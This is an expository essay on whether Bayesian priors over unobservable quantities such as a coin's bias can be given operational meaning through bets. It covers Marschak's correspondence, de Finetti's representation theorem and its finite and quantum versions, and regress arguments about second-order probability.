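Imaginary bets also give people little reason to think carefully. Robert Winkler raised this problem with a version of Marschak's method in which a person prices a series of draws that never take place. He thought the threat of real draws might keep the person honest for a while, but that they would eventually notice none were coming and might lose interest. Miyasawa's bettor lacks even this temporary incentive, because they know from the start that no prize is coming.

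### Spoken numbers

The psychologist Ward Edwards thought that Marschak was making the problem harder than it was, because the simplest way to discover someone's opinion is to ask. He didn't understand the distinction between words and actions, and wrote, "Why aren't words actions?" Every method gives somewhat inconsistent results with real people, and Edwards knew of no evidence that the numbers people state fit their choices any worse than their choices fit one another. If anything, he thought, the evidence suggested that the stated numbers fit better.

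Edwards also denied that opinions about hypotheses differ in kind from opinions about data. His example was a bag that holds either 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, or 300 red and 700 blue. An opinion about the bag and an opinion about the next chip both describe the person who holds them, and the two must be consistent. Somebody who is 90 per cent sure that the bag is mostly red should give a red chip a probability of $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3=0.66$. Stating a probability for the hypothesis therefore commits the speaker to prices for bets on chips that people will see.

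Anyone can settle a bet on the bag by emptying it. Where that is impossible, Edwards saw no sharp line between evidence that settles a question and evidence that only bears on it, so he chose an arbitrary threshold. He called evidence overwhelming if it would move someone from even odds to at least a million to one.

This suggests a workable contract, in which two people could agree that the bet on the mostly red bag wins if red gets 17 chips ahead before blue does. If the two bags are equally probable at the start, and people return each chip after drawing it, each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. A lead of 17 chips, which would usually take about forty draws, puts the odds in favour of the leading colour's bag above a million to one, so fewer than one in a million of these bets would go to the wrong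 side.

The same contract on a coin's bias would take longer to settle. Starting from the flat prior, a coin that shows 60 per cent heads would need about 540 tosses before the odds that its bias is above one half reached a million to one, and a coin that shows 51 per cent heads would need more than 50,000. The contract would also be harder to settle, because the odds now depend on a prior over all the possible biases, and the two sides would have to agree on one before they could agree on who had won. Even with the bags, the contract is a bet on whether red or blue first gets 17 chips ahead, which is the kind of bet that Savage's reading allows. Its terms don't refer to what is inside the bags.

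Winkler was more sympathetic than Marschak to numbers that people merely state, because scoring rules can give people a reason to state them honestly. But scoring rules, like bets, need an "actual value", and Winkler concluded that the original problem would remain unless somebody devised a penalty that depended on sample results. Scoring a person's predictions for the next hundred tosses rewards honesty about the tosses, but two priors that give the tosses the same probabilities will always get the same score.

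### What coherence requires

De Finetti's conditions for a bet suggest that the rules of probability may not bind someone whose bets nobody can settle, a question none of the correspondents raised. For de Finetti, an event must be something that neither side knows yet, and both sides must have agreed in advance on what would show whether it had happened. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014) formalized these conditions in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*.

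Flaminio and colleagues compare two statements about Russell Square in London: that it will rain there tomorrow, and that a particular number of raindrops fell there last winter. Each is true or false, and nobody knows which, but only the first will ever be decided. Suppose someone spends 50 cents on a ticket that pays a dollar if the raindrop statement is found to be true. The ticket will never pay out, so the buyer is certain to lose the 50 cents. Flaminio and colleagues prove that zero is the only coherent price for a bet on a statement that can never be decided.

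The result also applies to the statement's negation. If nobody can ever decide whether a coin's bias is above one half, a bet that it is should cost nothing, and so should a bet that it isn't. The two prices then add up to 0, not to 1 as ordinary probabilities would.

Some statements about a coin's bias can be proved by observation but not disproved. Under the usual model, a single head proves that the bias is greater than zero, but no run of tails, however long, proves that it equals zero. Flaminio and colleagues discuss a similar statement, that a computer program will eventually stop. If it stops, people will see it stop, but if it runs forever, they may never be able to tell. Their theory does not assign a price to bets on such a statement.

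This conflicts with Berkovitz's view that nobody's beliefs about undecidable statements can be incoherent. In his version of de Finetti's scoring rule, the total penalty is

$$L=\sum_i H_i\left(\frac{E_i-d_i}{k_i}\right)^2,$$

where $d_i$ is the person's stated degree of belief in an event, $E_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $k_i$ is a constant chosen beforehand. The extra factor $H_i$ is 1 if people can verify the event and 0 if they can't. For a statement about a coin's exact bias $H_i$ is 0, so a person can say 0.7, or 0.2, or 0.7 for the statement and 0.7 for its negation, and the penalty stays the same. The two accounts disagree because they treat the money differently. Flaminio and colleagues let the bookmaker keep the price of a ticket that never comes up for payment, whereas on Berkovitz's account an unfinished bet costs nobody anything. Neither arrangement gives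 a reason to price a statement about the bias at 0.7 rather than at some other number.

De Finetti's restriction also reaches combinations of events. Berkovitz (2012), in *The World According to de Finetti*, quotes a passage in which de Finetti considers two events, $A$ and $B$, that people can observe separately but not together. De Finetti refused to call "$A$ and $B$" an event. If people can check both, coherence requires that

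$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)\le 1,$$

which is the rule that bound de Finetti's numerologist. If no observation could check both lottery numbers, the pair would have no probability, and the numerologist would be under no such obligation. Berkovitz applies this to quantum mechanics, where no experiment can measure a particle's spin in two different directions at once.

A strict reading of de Finetti also has awkward consequences for statistics. Take the statement that a coin's bias is above one half and its next toss will be heads. A tail proves the statement false, but a head leaves it undecided. Revising a prior with Bayes' theorem requires a probability for this kind of combination. On the strict reading, the joint distribution of mint, coins and tosses isn't a set of coherent beliefs, and coherence applies only to the distribution of the tosses, after the mint and coins have been integrated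 out. A statistician can still use the joint distribution as a step in the calculation, which is how Savage and DeGroot understood it.

It is uncertain how strict the reading should be. De Finetti sometimes attached a probability to an event only on condition that somebody makes the observation that would verify it. Berkovitz points out that this observation can't itself need a probability, because it would then need a further observation to verify it, and so on without end. He thinks de Finetti had a weaker requirement in mind, that people could verify the event in principle. The results of a thousand tosses would easily meet this requirement, and perhaps those of a googolplex would too. An exact bias would meet it only if an endless series of tosses counts as verification, which de Finetti left open.

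### Randolph's question

Paul Randolph of New Mexico State University imagined an urn of numbered disks and an experimenter whose initial probabilities for the numbers roughly follow a normal curve. The experimenter may not know what mean and standard deviation the curve should have. The experimenter could estimate them from some early draws or give them a prior of their own, which would today be called a hyperprior. "What kind of an operational meaning could we ascribe to these probabilities?" Randolph asked, and answered, "I do not know." None of the other letters in Marschak's collection discusses the question.

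An earlier passage in Randolph's letter shows why somebody might want a hyperprior. An experimenter starts with a flat prior over the proportion of red balls in an urn and draws a red ball, so the probability of red on the next draw should be 2/3. The experimenter then says "oops", decides that the initial probability of red should have been 0.60 instead of 0.50, and chooses a new beta prior to match. The probability of a second red is now 0.70. Randolph wondered whether to let the experimenter do this again after the next ball. De Finetti, as Berkovitz reports, distinguished between updating an opinion on new evidence and replacing it with another. Randolph's experimenter does the second. Someone with a hyperprior gives weights to several possible priors in advance and updates those weights by Bayes' theorem after each draw, so they don't have to replace their prior after seeing the results.

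Miyasawa's imaginary bets help little with a hyperprior. One can imagine settling a bet on an urn by opening it and counting the balls, but there is nothing similar to count for a mint's parameters $a$ and $b$. The closest substitute is probably Schlaifer's device applied twice, with a googolplex of coins and a googolplex of tosses of each.

Savage's reading extends more easily to the hyperprior. With the mint that has two possible settings, $a=8$ and $b=2$ or the reverse, a head on one coin raises the price of a bet on heads for another, and people can place and settle bets on both coins.

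Edwards's contract also works here, and quickly. If people toss each new coin once, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first setting by 4 and each tail divides them by 4. A lead of ten heads over tails, which usually takes about 17 coins, puts the odds past a million to one.

The contract settles this quickly only because the two settings are so different. Suppose instead that the choice is between $a=8$, $b=2$ and $a=80$, $b=20$. Coins from both mints land heads 80 per cent of the time on average, but the second mint's coins are much more alike. People who toss each coin only once can never tell the two mints apart, however many coins they use. The statistician Herman Chernoff noted this limitation in his reply to Marschak, explaining that single tosses of many coins give an estimate of the average bias but not of the average of its square. Two tosses of each coin do distinguish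 the mints, because the probability of two heads is about 0.655 under the first setting and 0.642 under the second. The difference is so small that a bet between them would take more than four thousand coins to settle.

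## Can a prior be recovered from bets on observable events?

Marschak could not settle a bet on the contents of a sealed urn, so he proposed to calculate a person's prior over the contents from their bets on the balls. His simplest case has two urns, with a proportion $p_1$ of red balls in one and $p_2$ in the other. Somebody draws balls from one of the urns, returning each ball before the next draw, and nobody will ever find out which urn it is. If a person gives the first urn a probability of $f_1$, their probability of red on the first draw is

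$$r_1=f_1p_1+(1-f_1)p_2.$$

Bets on the first ball reveal $r_1$, and Marschak solved the equation for the number that no bet reveals directly:

$$f_1=\frac{r_1-p_2}{p_1-p_2}.$$

Suppose the proportions are 0.8 and 0.3, and the person will pay 60 cents for a one-dollar ticket on red. Then $f_1=(0.6-0.3)/(0.8-0.3)=0.6$. This value also determines what they should pay for tickets on later draws. Their probability of two reds is $0.6\times0.8^2+0.4\times0.3^2=0.42$, so after one red ball their probability of another is $0.42/0.6=0.70$. After one black ball, their probability of red is $0.18/0.4=0.45$. A first price of 90 cents would make $f_1$ equal to 1.2, which is not a probability, so nobody who accepts the description of the urns can consistently pay that much.

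With more urns, the calculation needs more prices. Marschak's procedure asked for a new price after each draw. Savage pointed out that it is enough to ask, before anyone draws a ball, for the probability $r(k)$ that the first $k$ balls will all be red. With $n$ urns,

$$r(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,p_i^{\,k},$$

and the prices for $k=1$ up to $n-1$ determine all the $f_i$, as long as no two urns have the same proportion of red. Take three urns with proportions 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A person who pays 50 cents for a ticket on red and 29.5 cents for a ticket on two reds must give the urns probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If they paid less than 25 cents or more than 34 cents for two reds, at least one urn would end up with a negative probability.

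Marschak offered the method to show that a prior can have an operational meaning, not as a plan for an experiment. He expected a real experiment to show that "no mortal is consistent."

His calculation starts from a list of possible urns, but there is no such list for a coin, and de Finetti doubted that bias is a real property of the coin.

### From exchangeable tosses to a prior

De Finetti's representation theorem does without the list. He presented it to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna in 1928, according to *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (2021). It concerns someone who regards an endless sequence of tosses as exchangeable. As Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state the theorem, there is then exactly one probability distribution $F$ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that every particular sequence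 of $n$ tosses with $s$ heads has probability

$$\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dF(p).$$

The notation $dF(p)$ allows for a prior that puts positive probability on a single value. For a smooth prior such as the beta distribution, it means the same as $f(p)\,dp$.

The integral is the usual coin model, with an unknown bias and a prior $F$ over it. But the theorem assumes only exchangeability, which is a condition on a person's opinions about heads and tails. Someone who treats the tosses as exchangeable but thinks talk of a bias is nonsense will quote the same prices as someone who believes in the bias and has the prior $F$.

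*De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) gives a short proof by David Heath and William Sudderth. The first $n$ tosses are treated as part of a much longer run of $N$. If the person learned only that the long run contained $j$ heads, exchangeability would make every arrangement of those heads equally probable. The first $n$ tosses would then be like $n$ balls drawn without replacement from an urn with $j$ white balls and $N-j$ black ones. The person doesn't know $j$, but they have probabilities for it because the number of heads in $N$ tosses is observable. Averaging over $j$ gives the exact probability of any result in the first $n$ tosses.

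As $N$ grows, drawing a few balls has less effect on the proportions left in the urn, so it matters less whether they are put back. With replacement, a particular sequence would have probability $y^s(1-y)^{n-s}$, where $y=j/N$ is the proportion of white balls. The probability without replacement differs from this by at most $n(n-1)/2N$, which tends to zero. The person's distribution for $y$ also converges to a limit, $F$.

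Pólya's urn, which gives the same probabilities as a flat prior, shows how quickly this happens. Every number of white balls in the first $N$ draws is equally probable, and the exact probability that the first two draws are both white is 1/3. Treating those two draws as draws with replacement from an urn containing the first $N$ balls drawn gives 0.35 for $N = 10$, 0.335 for $N = 100$, and 0.3335 for $N = 1000$.

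The proof also explains what a prior is about. *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem* (2021) uses a person's distribution for the observed proportion of heads in $n$ tosses as a stand-in for the prior, and notes that this distribution converges to the prior as $n$ grows. Schlaifer's suggestion to think about the fraction of heads in a googolplex of tosses therefore amounts to using the same stand-in with a very large $n$ instead of taking the limit.

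The theorem describes a person's probabilities for the tosses, not how the tosses come about. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give the example of a person drawing balls, with replacement, from an urn of unknown composition. The person's probabilities match those of an experiment in which somebody first picks the composition at random, but nobody did so here. The composition is fixed, and the prior describes what the person knows about it.

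De Finetti extended the theorem from heads and tails to arbitrary real numbers in 1937, as *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) recounts. The unknown is then much larger, because the prior is a distribution over every distribution that the measurements might follow. To reach DeGroot's model, with its normal curve and one unknown mean, a person therefore needs opinions about the observations beyond exchangeability. Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, adds that when nothing narrows down the possible distributions, the prior can strongly affect the conclusions however large the sample is.

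### How many bets fix a prior?

According to the theorem, a ticket that pays a dollar for $k$ heads in the first $k$ tosses should cost

$$r(k)=\int_0^1 p^{k}\,dF(p).$$

This average of $p^k$ is called the $k$-th *moment* of the prior. The first moment is the mean, and $r(2)-r(1)^2$ is the variance. All the other prices follow by subtraction. For example, the toss after two heads is either a head or a tail, so the probability of two heads and then a tail is $r(2)-r(3)$. Under the flat prior that is $1/3-1/4=1/12$.

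The complete list of moments determines the prior. Savage credited this result to the mathematician Felix Hausdorff, and *A nonstandard proof of de Finetti's theorem* (2019) explains why it holds. The moments are the prior averages of the powers of $p$, so they determine the average of every polynomial. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as one likes, so the moments also determine the averages of all those functions. Two different priors can't give the same average for every continuous function.

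Claims about a coin's bias therefore translate into claims about tosses. Someone who says "I'm sure the bias is at most one half" is committed, for every $k$, to paying at most $1/2^k$ dollars for a ticket that pays one dollar if $k$ tosses in a row land heads. Anyone who gives even a small probability to a bias above 0.51 will pay more than that for some large enough $k$.

A finite number of prices is usually not enough. Marschak suspected this, and the economist Karl Borch confirmed it in his letter. The first $T$ prices give the first $T$ moments, and infinitely many priors will generally share them. Compare a person with a flat prior to someone who is certain that the bias is either 0.211 or 0.789 and considers the two equally probable. (The exact values are $\tfrac12\pm\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt3}$.) These are very different opinions, but the two people agree on the price of every bet on the first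 three tosses:

| Ticket | Flat prior | Two possible biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 1 toss | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 heads in 2 tosses | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 heads in 3 tosses | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 4 heads in 4 tosses | 0.200 | 0.194 |
| 10 heads in 10 tosses | 0.091 | 0.047 |

A prior on three possible biases can match the flat prior over more tosses than a prior on two. If someone gives probability 5/18 to a bias of 0.113, 8/18 to 0.5 and 5/18 to 0.887, their prices match those of the flat prior for all bets on five tosses. For any particular sequence of six tosses, the two prices for a one-dollar ticket differ by less than a twentieth of a cent, and no real person quotes prices that precisely. In practice, then, we can learn a prior's mean and spread from bets on a few tosses much better than its shape.

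Bets on long runs are more informative about the prior's shape. In his letter, Thomas Ferguson, a statistician at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested skipping the moments and asking about the proportion of heads in a long run, much as Schlaifer did.

A few bets can also be enough if we assume the prior's shape. Randolph noted that two prices fix a beta prior. If a person's probability of heads is $a/(a+b)=1/2$ at first and $(a+1)/(a+b+1)=2/3$ after one head, then $a=b=1$. But the person with two possible biases in the table would give the same two answers. The two prices therefore determine the prior only if we assume it is a beta distribution, and no bet on two tosses can test that assumption.

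Savage described cases in which two prices are enough without any such assumption. If $r(2)=r(1)^2$, the prior has no variance, so all of its probability lies at $r(1)$. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket on one head and 36 cents for a ticket on two is certain that the bias is 0.6. At the other extreme, if $r(2)=r(1)$, the person is sure that a second toss will repeat the first, so the bias must be either 0 or 1. Both opinions are unusual, since the first person would not change their price even after a million tails, and the second would learn the coin's bias from one toss.

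### Graves's question

The axioms that require a consistent person's probabilities to obey the usual rules concern events on which people can bet directly. Marschak applied Bayes' theorem to the contents of an urn, on which people can bet only indirectly, and then told the person what they must pay for the next ball. In the discussion after DeGroot's talk, Glenn Graves asked whether this requirement follows from the original axioms or needs stronger ones.

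Savage answered that "no new postulates are needed." A prior $F$ exists if and only if the person treats the draws as exchangeable. The prices $r(k)$ are a possible list of moments exactly when subtraction never produces a negative probability for any number of reds followed by any number of blacks. Each of these conditions restricts the probability of a sequence that people can observe.

This is a complete answer for the coin, but Marschak's two urns need more care. Suppose the person prices red at 0.60 on the first draw and then, after a red ball, prices another red at 0.65 instead of 0.70. These two prices are coherent, since a beta prior with $a=4.2$ and $b=2.8$ gives both. They conflict only with the assumption, which nobody can bet on, that the proportion of red is either 0.8 or 0.3.

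Even so, the assumption restricts bets on the draws. Someone who accepts it is certain that $(p-0.8)(p-0.3)$ is zero. The square of that expression must then average zero under their prior, and multiplying it out gives

$$r(4)-2.2\,r(3)+1.69\,r(2)-0.528\,r(1)+0.0576=0.$$

Every $r$ in this equation is the price of a ticket on at most four draws. If a person's prices satisfy the equation, and they regard the draws as exchangeable however long the series, then a person who opens at 0.60 must quote 0.70 after a red ball. If they quote 0.65, a bookmaker can guarantee that they lose money by using bets on a long but finite series of draws. So Savage was right about the urns too, although the person has to express their assumption about the urns as an opinion about four draws.

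His answer depends on exchangeability, which coherence doesn't require. Someone who expects a coin to wear down, or thinks the person tossing it is getting better at producing heads, can have coherent prices that no prior over a single bias would give.

### Sequences that come to an end

Real sequences of coin tosses are finite, and the theorem is false for finite sequences. Gavalakis and colleagues repeat a counterexample from Persi Diaconis. An urn holds one white ball and one black ball, and somebody draws both without replacement. White then black has probability 1/2, and so does black then white, so the two draws are exchangeable. If a prior over the bias $p$ represented them, the average of $p^2$ would have to be zero because two whites are impossible, and the average of $(1-p)^2$ would have to be zero because two blacks are impossible. The bias would then be 0 with certainty and also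 1 with certainty, so no such prior exists.

The example depends on there being only two draws. In any three draws from two colours, at least two must match, so nobody can be certain that every pair out of three will differ. The longer the sequence, the more coherence restricts opinions of this kind. Suppose a person's probability of heads on each toss is 1/2. If there are only two tosses, they can coherently give two heads a probability of zero. If the first two tosses belong to an exchangeable sequence of four, the lowest coherent probability of two heads is 1/6. This minimum rises to 0.222 for a sequence of ten, 0.2475 for a hundred, and 0.25 for an endless sequence, which is also the probability they would give if they were certain the coin was fair.

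Diaconis (1977), in *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability*, showed that a prior can almost represent a short exchangeable sequence if the sequence could be the beginning of a long exchangeable one. The error is inversely proportional to the length of the longer sequence. Diaconis and David Freedman gave explicit bounds in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). If $n$ coin tosses are exchangeable, some prior gives every event in the first $k$ tosses a probability within $2k/n$ of the person's own. For ten tosses out of a thousand, the difference is at most 0.02. If each observation can take any number of values, the bound is $k(k-1)/2n$, or 0.045 in the same case. They also showed that, in general, neither error can shrink at a faster rate.

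The first half of Heath and Sudderth's proof is an exact theorem for finite sequences. Any exchangeable sequence of $N$ tosses has the same probabilities as draws without replacement from an urn of $N$ balls, with a distribution over the number of white ones. That distribution is the person's distribution for the total number of heads, so they can bet on it and settle the bet by counting. The prices $r(1)$ to $r(N)$ are enough to determine it completely. Hill recommended this finite version for practical statistics and would have used the infinite theorem only for approximations and insight. He also argued that the usual sharp distinction between predicting observations and estimating parameters is largely an illusion. This seems right for the coin, at least. With a thousand tosses to come, a prior on the bias and a distribution for the number of heads lead to nearly the same bets, though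 only the prior requires an idealisation.

### One observation from each source

The representation theorem relies on repeated tosses of the same coin. Chernoff observed that if each coin is tossed only once, even an unlimited supply of coins reveals only the average bias. Ferguson's letter in Marschak's collection shows that this limitation is not due to a single toss having only two possible results.

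His example is a measurement $x$ that can fall anywhere between $-1$ and 1, with density

$$f(x\mid\theta)=\frac{1+\theta x}{2}.$$

The parameter $\theta$ also lies between $-1$ and 1. It tilts the density, which is flat when $\theta=0$ and slopes towards larger values of $x$ when $\theta$ is positive. Averaging over a prior for $\theta$ gives a single measurement the density

$$h(x)=\frac{1+x\,E(\theta)}{2},$$

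where $E(\theta)$ is the prior's mean. Nothing else about the prior appears in the formula. A person who is certain that $\theta$ is zero and a person who thinks it is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$ both expect a flat density. They would agree on every bet about one measurement, even though a measurement has infinitely many possible values.

The two people begin to disagree when the same $\theta$ produces two measurements. Each measurement is positive with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\theta}{4}$, so the person who is certain that $\theta=0$ gives two positive results a probability of 0.25. The other person averages $0.75^2$ and $0.25^2$ and gets 0.3125. Ferguson used the same idea to recover the whole prior. If a positive measurement counts as heads, the example is equivalent to a coin that lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\theta}{4}$, and bets on long runs of measurements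 reveal the prior for that probability and therefore for $\theta$.

Other models don't have this problem. If each measurement follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, one measurement per $\theta$ is enough in principle to recover the prior. The distribution of the measurements is the prior blurred by normal errors of a known size, and this blurring can be undone mathematically. Whether bets can reveal a prior therefore depends on the model and on how many observations share a parameter, and this dependence matters more with hyperpriors.

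Repetition helps only if the parameter is identifiable. In the salmon example, bets on any number of counts could reveal a person's prior for the product of the number of fish and the detection probability, but not their prior for either one separately.

Chernoff described a similar case from his work on scoring examinations. A question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and A is correct. Some students know this, some have ruled out B, some have ruled out C, and the rest have no idea. Everyone who is unsure guesses at random among the answers they have not ruled out. Suppose half the class know the answer and half have no idea. Two thirds will then answer A, and a sixth will choose each of B and C. But the same results would appear if a third knew the answer, a third had ruled out B and a third had ruled out C. Adding more students who answer the same question can't distinguish these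 two cases, so a bet on their answers can't reveal which one a person considers more probable.

### Unknown quantum states

Physicists have faced a version of Marschak's problem. In quantum mechanics, a system's *state*, usually written $\rho$, is the mathematical object from which physicists calculate the probabilities of all possible measurement results. They often speak of an "unknown quantum state". Some physicists, however, think that a state describes what somebody knows about a system rather than the system itself. Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2001) acknowledge in *Unknown Quantum States* that this view makes the phrase an oxymoron, because if a state is somebody's knowledge, that person knows it.

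The phrase "unknown quantum state" is hard to avoid in quantum-state tomography, a standard laboratory procedure. A device produces many systems, supposedly all in the same state, and an experimenter measures them to find out what that state is. Caves and colleagues consider it contrived to imagine a "man in the box" who knows the state when the experimenter doesn't. They prefer to restate the problem without an unknown state, as de Finetti did for a coin with an unknown bias.

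The restatement begins with the experimenter's own state for $N$ of the systems together, $\rho^{(N)}$. It is exchangeable if swapping the systems around leaves it unchanged and if the experimenter could extend it to any larger number of systems in the same way. The quantum version of the theorem, which Hudson and Moody first proved in 1976, says that any exchangeable state has the form

$$\rho^{(N)}=\int P(\rho)\,\rho^{\otimes N}\,d\rho,$$

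where $\rho^{\otimes N}$ stands for $N$ separate systems that are all in the state $\rho$. There is only one such $P$, and it plays the part of the prior. The experimenter can therefore reason as if the device always prepares the same unknown state, without having to believe that it does.

Caves and colleagues found a simpler proof that relies on de Finetti's original theorem. They imagine making the same measurement on every system, one whose result probabilities are just enough to determine a state. For the simplest quantum systems, such as the spin of an electron, this measurement needs four possible results. Since the experimenter's state is exchangeable, so are their probabilities for the results, and de Finetti's theorem supplies a prior over the possible sets of four probabilities. Some of these sets do not match any quantum state. If the prior gave them any weight, the formula would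 assign a probability greater than 1 to a long enough run of results from some other measurement. The prior must therefore give them no weight, which makes it a prior over quantum states.

As with coins, the theorem requires that the state extend to larger numbers of particles. Three particles can share an entangled state that stays the same when they swap places but cannot be part of any exchangeable state of four. The theorem also depends on quantum mechanics using complex numbers, and it fails in an otherwise identical theory that uses only real ones. In that theory, an equal mixture of "every spin points up along the $y$ axis" and "every spin points down along it" is an acceptable exchangeable state, because the imaginary parts cancel. But the two states in the mixture both need imaginary numbers, so the theory excludes them and leaves no unknown state for a prior to be about.

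On this account, tomography is a way for people to reach agreement. Two experimenters who both consider the systems exchangeable, and who don't rule out any state in advance, will make almost the same predictions after enough suitable measurements. The same is true of two people who toss a coin many times.

Timpson (2008), in *Quantum Bayesianism*, defends this view of quantum states against the charge that it reduces physics to a tool for prediction, but he thinks it has trouble with explanation. Physicists often explain how a large object behaves by the properties of its parts, which they describe with quantum states. If a state only summarizes somebody's expectations, it is unclear how such explanations work. The representation theorem can't resolve this disagreement, because a physicist who believes that the device really prepares one particular state can accept the same equation and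 read $P(\rho)$ as an opinion about which state it is.

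## Does a probability of a probability start an infinite regress?

A person's bets on a coin can reveal, at least roughly, their prior over its bias, but the person may feel unsure of that prior. A hyperprior expresses this doubt as another layer of probabilities, which the person may also feel unsure of. A *second-order probability* is a probability of a statement about a probability. Critics have long objected that anyone who accepts second-order probabilities must also accept third-order probabilities, and so on without end.

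The complaint combines three worries. The first is that if a probability at each level has meaning only in terms of the level above, none of them acquires a meaning. The second is that whoever chooses a hyperprior seems to need a justification for it, then a justification for that justification, and so on. The third is that if each doubt about an opinion weakens it, and there is always another doubt, it seems that no opinion can survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes regresses that only reveal some other fault in a theory from regresses that may themselves be a reason to reject it, so the three worries need separate answers.

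### Meaning and justification

In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987), the computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrated the worry about meaning with a thermometer. Suppose the mind contains something like a thermometer that takes in statements and gives out degrees of certainty. It is unclear how anyone could apply it to its own readings, or whether they would need another instrument to measure its reliability. Defining probability as a frequency doesn't help either, because if a probability is the proportion of times an event happens, a second-order probability must be the proportion of times a proportion happens, and Pearl thought it hopeless to count those.

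These difficulties arise only if each distribution has to get its meaning from a higher level. In the example of the mint, the hyperprior can get its meaning from the bets it implies. A distribution over the mint's settings implies a distribution over the biases of its coins, which implies a price for every bet on heads and tails. Someone who stops at the hyperprior has therefore already priced every such bet. They might add another level because they dislike those prices, but they don't need one to understand what the prices mean.

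Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, trace the demand for reasons back to the Greek sceptic Agrippa. In their example, someone believes there is a snake under the bed because a neighbour says one has escaped, believes the neighbour because of a text message from the police, and believes the police because of the director of the zoo. Someone who must give a reason for each belief has to go on forever, stop at a belief without giving a reason for it, or argue in a circle.

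A statistician defending a hyperprior faces the same choice, but so does a person who has never heard of hyperpriors and offers 60 cents for a ticket on the next toss. De Finetti asked for no further reasons once a person's prices were coherent, which is why he wouldn't call the numerologist's lottery predictions mistaken. People who find this too permissive object to personal probability in general, so giving up hyperpriors would not satisfy them.

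### Hume's accumulating doubts

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume began the regress of doubt with mathematics. A mathematician does not completely trust a proof they have just found. Their confidence grows each time they go over it, and grows further when friends approve. Even a proof therefore gives a person only a high probability, which they should correct for how often they have made mistakes. That correction is another judgement by the same fallible person, so it needs correcting too. Hume concluded that these endless corrections would leave nothing of the original belief, "however small the diminution by every new uncertainty".

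That last step is false. Suppose a person is 90 per cent sure of a sum, and each new doubt moves them part of the way towards 50 per cent, where they would have no opinion at all. If every doubt removes a tenth of the remaining distance, they are 64 per cent sure after ten doubts and barely over 50 per cent sure after fifty, as Hume predicted. But if successive doubts remove a quarter of the distance, then a ninth, then a sixteenth and so on, the person never falls below 70 per cent, because

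$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac19\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\cdots=\tfrac12.$$

Hume's conclusion follows only if the later doubts stay large enough. A doubt may also leave the number unchanged. Someone who thinks 90 per cent is equally likely to be five points too high or five points too low still has an average of 90 per cent.

Hume didn't expect anyone to lose all their beliefs. After a doubt or two, he wrote, the mind's action becomes "forc'd and unnatural", and further doubts have less influence on what a person feels. He took this as evidence that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning. Philosophers have mostly been unimpressed by the preceding argument. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes David Stove, who called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". That seems harsh, since the argument needs only one more assumption,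 about the size of the doubts.

### Savage's objections

Savage considered second-order probabilities in 1954 because he thought his own theory of personal probability had no way to express how sure a person is of a probability. Suppose someone considers all 32 results of five coin tosses equally probable, but also thinks that four or five heads are more probable than heads on the first two tosses. These opinions conflict, because the first implies that the probabilities of these events are 6/32 and 8/32, respectively. Most people would keep the first opinion and drop the second, since they feel surer of the first. Savage saw why someone might try to express how sure they are with another probability.

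Savage thought the attempt faced insurmountable difficulties, one of which Max Woodbury had pointed out to him. If the probability of an event $B$ is an uncertain quantity $b$ with its own distribution, then $B$ also has a single probability, the average of $b$ over that distribution. Savage called this average the *composite probability* of $B$. He concluded that "nothing would have been accomplished", because a person who introduced the second level to avoid committing to one number would still end up with one.

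Savage's other objection was that a second level seems to lead inevitably to an endless hierarchy, which is very hard to interpret and makes the theory less realistic. He added that Woodbury's point would still apply to an endless hierarchy. Averaging over more and more levels gives a sequence of numbers, and Savage expected that in any interpretable theory of this kind the sequence would have a limit, which would be the composite probability.

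### One toss and two tosses

Two people can assign the same composite probability to heads and still disagree about the coin's bias. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair and someone with a flat prior over its bias will both pay 50 cents for a dollar ticket on heads. But for a dollar ticket on two heads in a row, the first will pay 25 cents and the second 33. After seeing a head, only the person with the flat prior will change their price for the next toss.

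If a second-order distribution has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the composite probability of heads on one toss is $m$, and that of two heads in two tosses is $m^2+v$. The variance, which measures how unsure the person is about the chance, affects only the second probability. Woodbury's averaging also gives one number for "two heads", so his point holds for any event taken alone. But replacing the second-order distribution requires a composite probability for every sequence of tosses, and together these make up the predictive distribution.

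Savage knew that people with different opinions about a coin could set the same price of 50 cents for heads. He remarked that a person may be sure that the probability of heads on a penny's first toss is 1/2 and also be convinced that the penny either always lands heads or always lands tails.

Pearl's variation on the trick penny shows how much a person's probability for heads can change and then return to its starting value. A defective machine makes coins of which 49 per cent have two heads, 49 per cent have two tails, and the rest are fair. Anyone who knows this should give heads a probability of 0.50 on the first toss of a new coin. After one head, they should give another head a probability of 0.99. If the second toss lands tails, the coin must be fair. The composite probability of heads is then 0.50 again, as it was before the first toss, but now no further result can change it.

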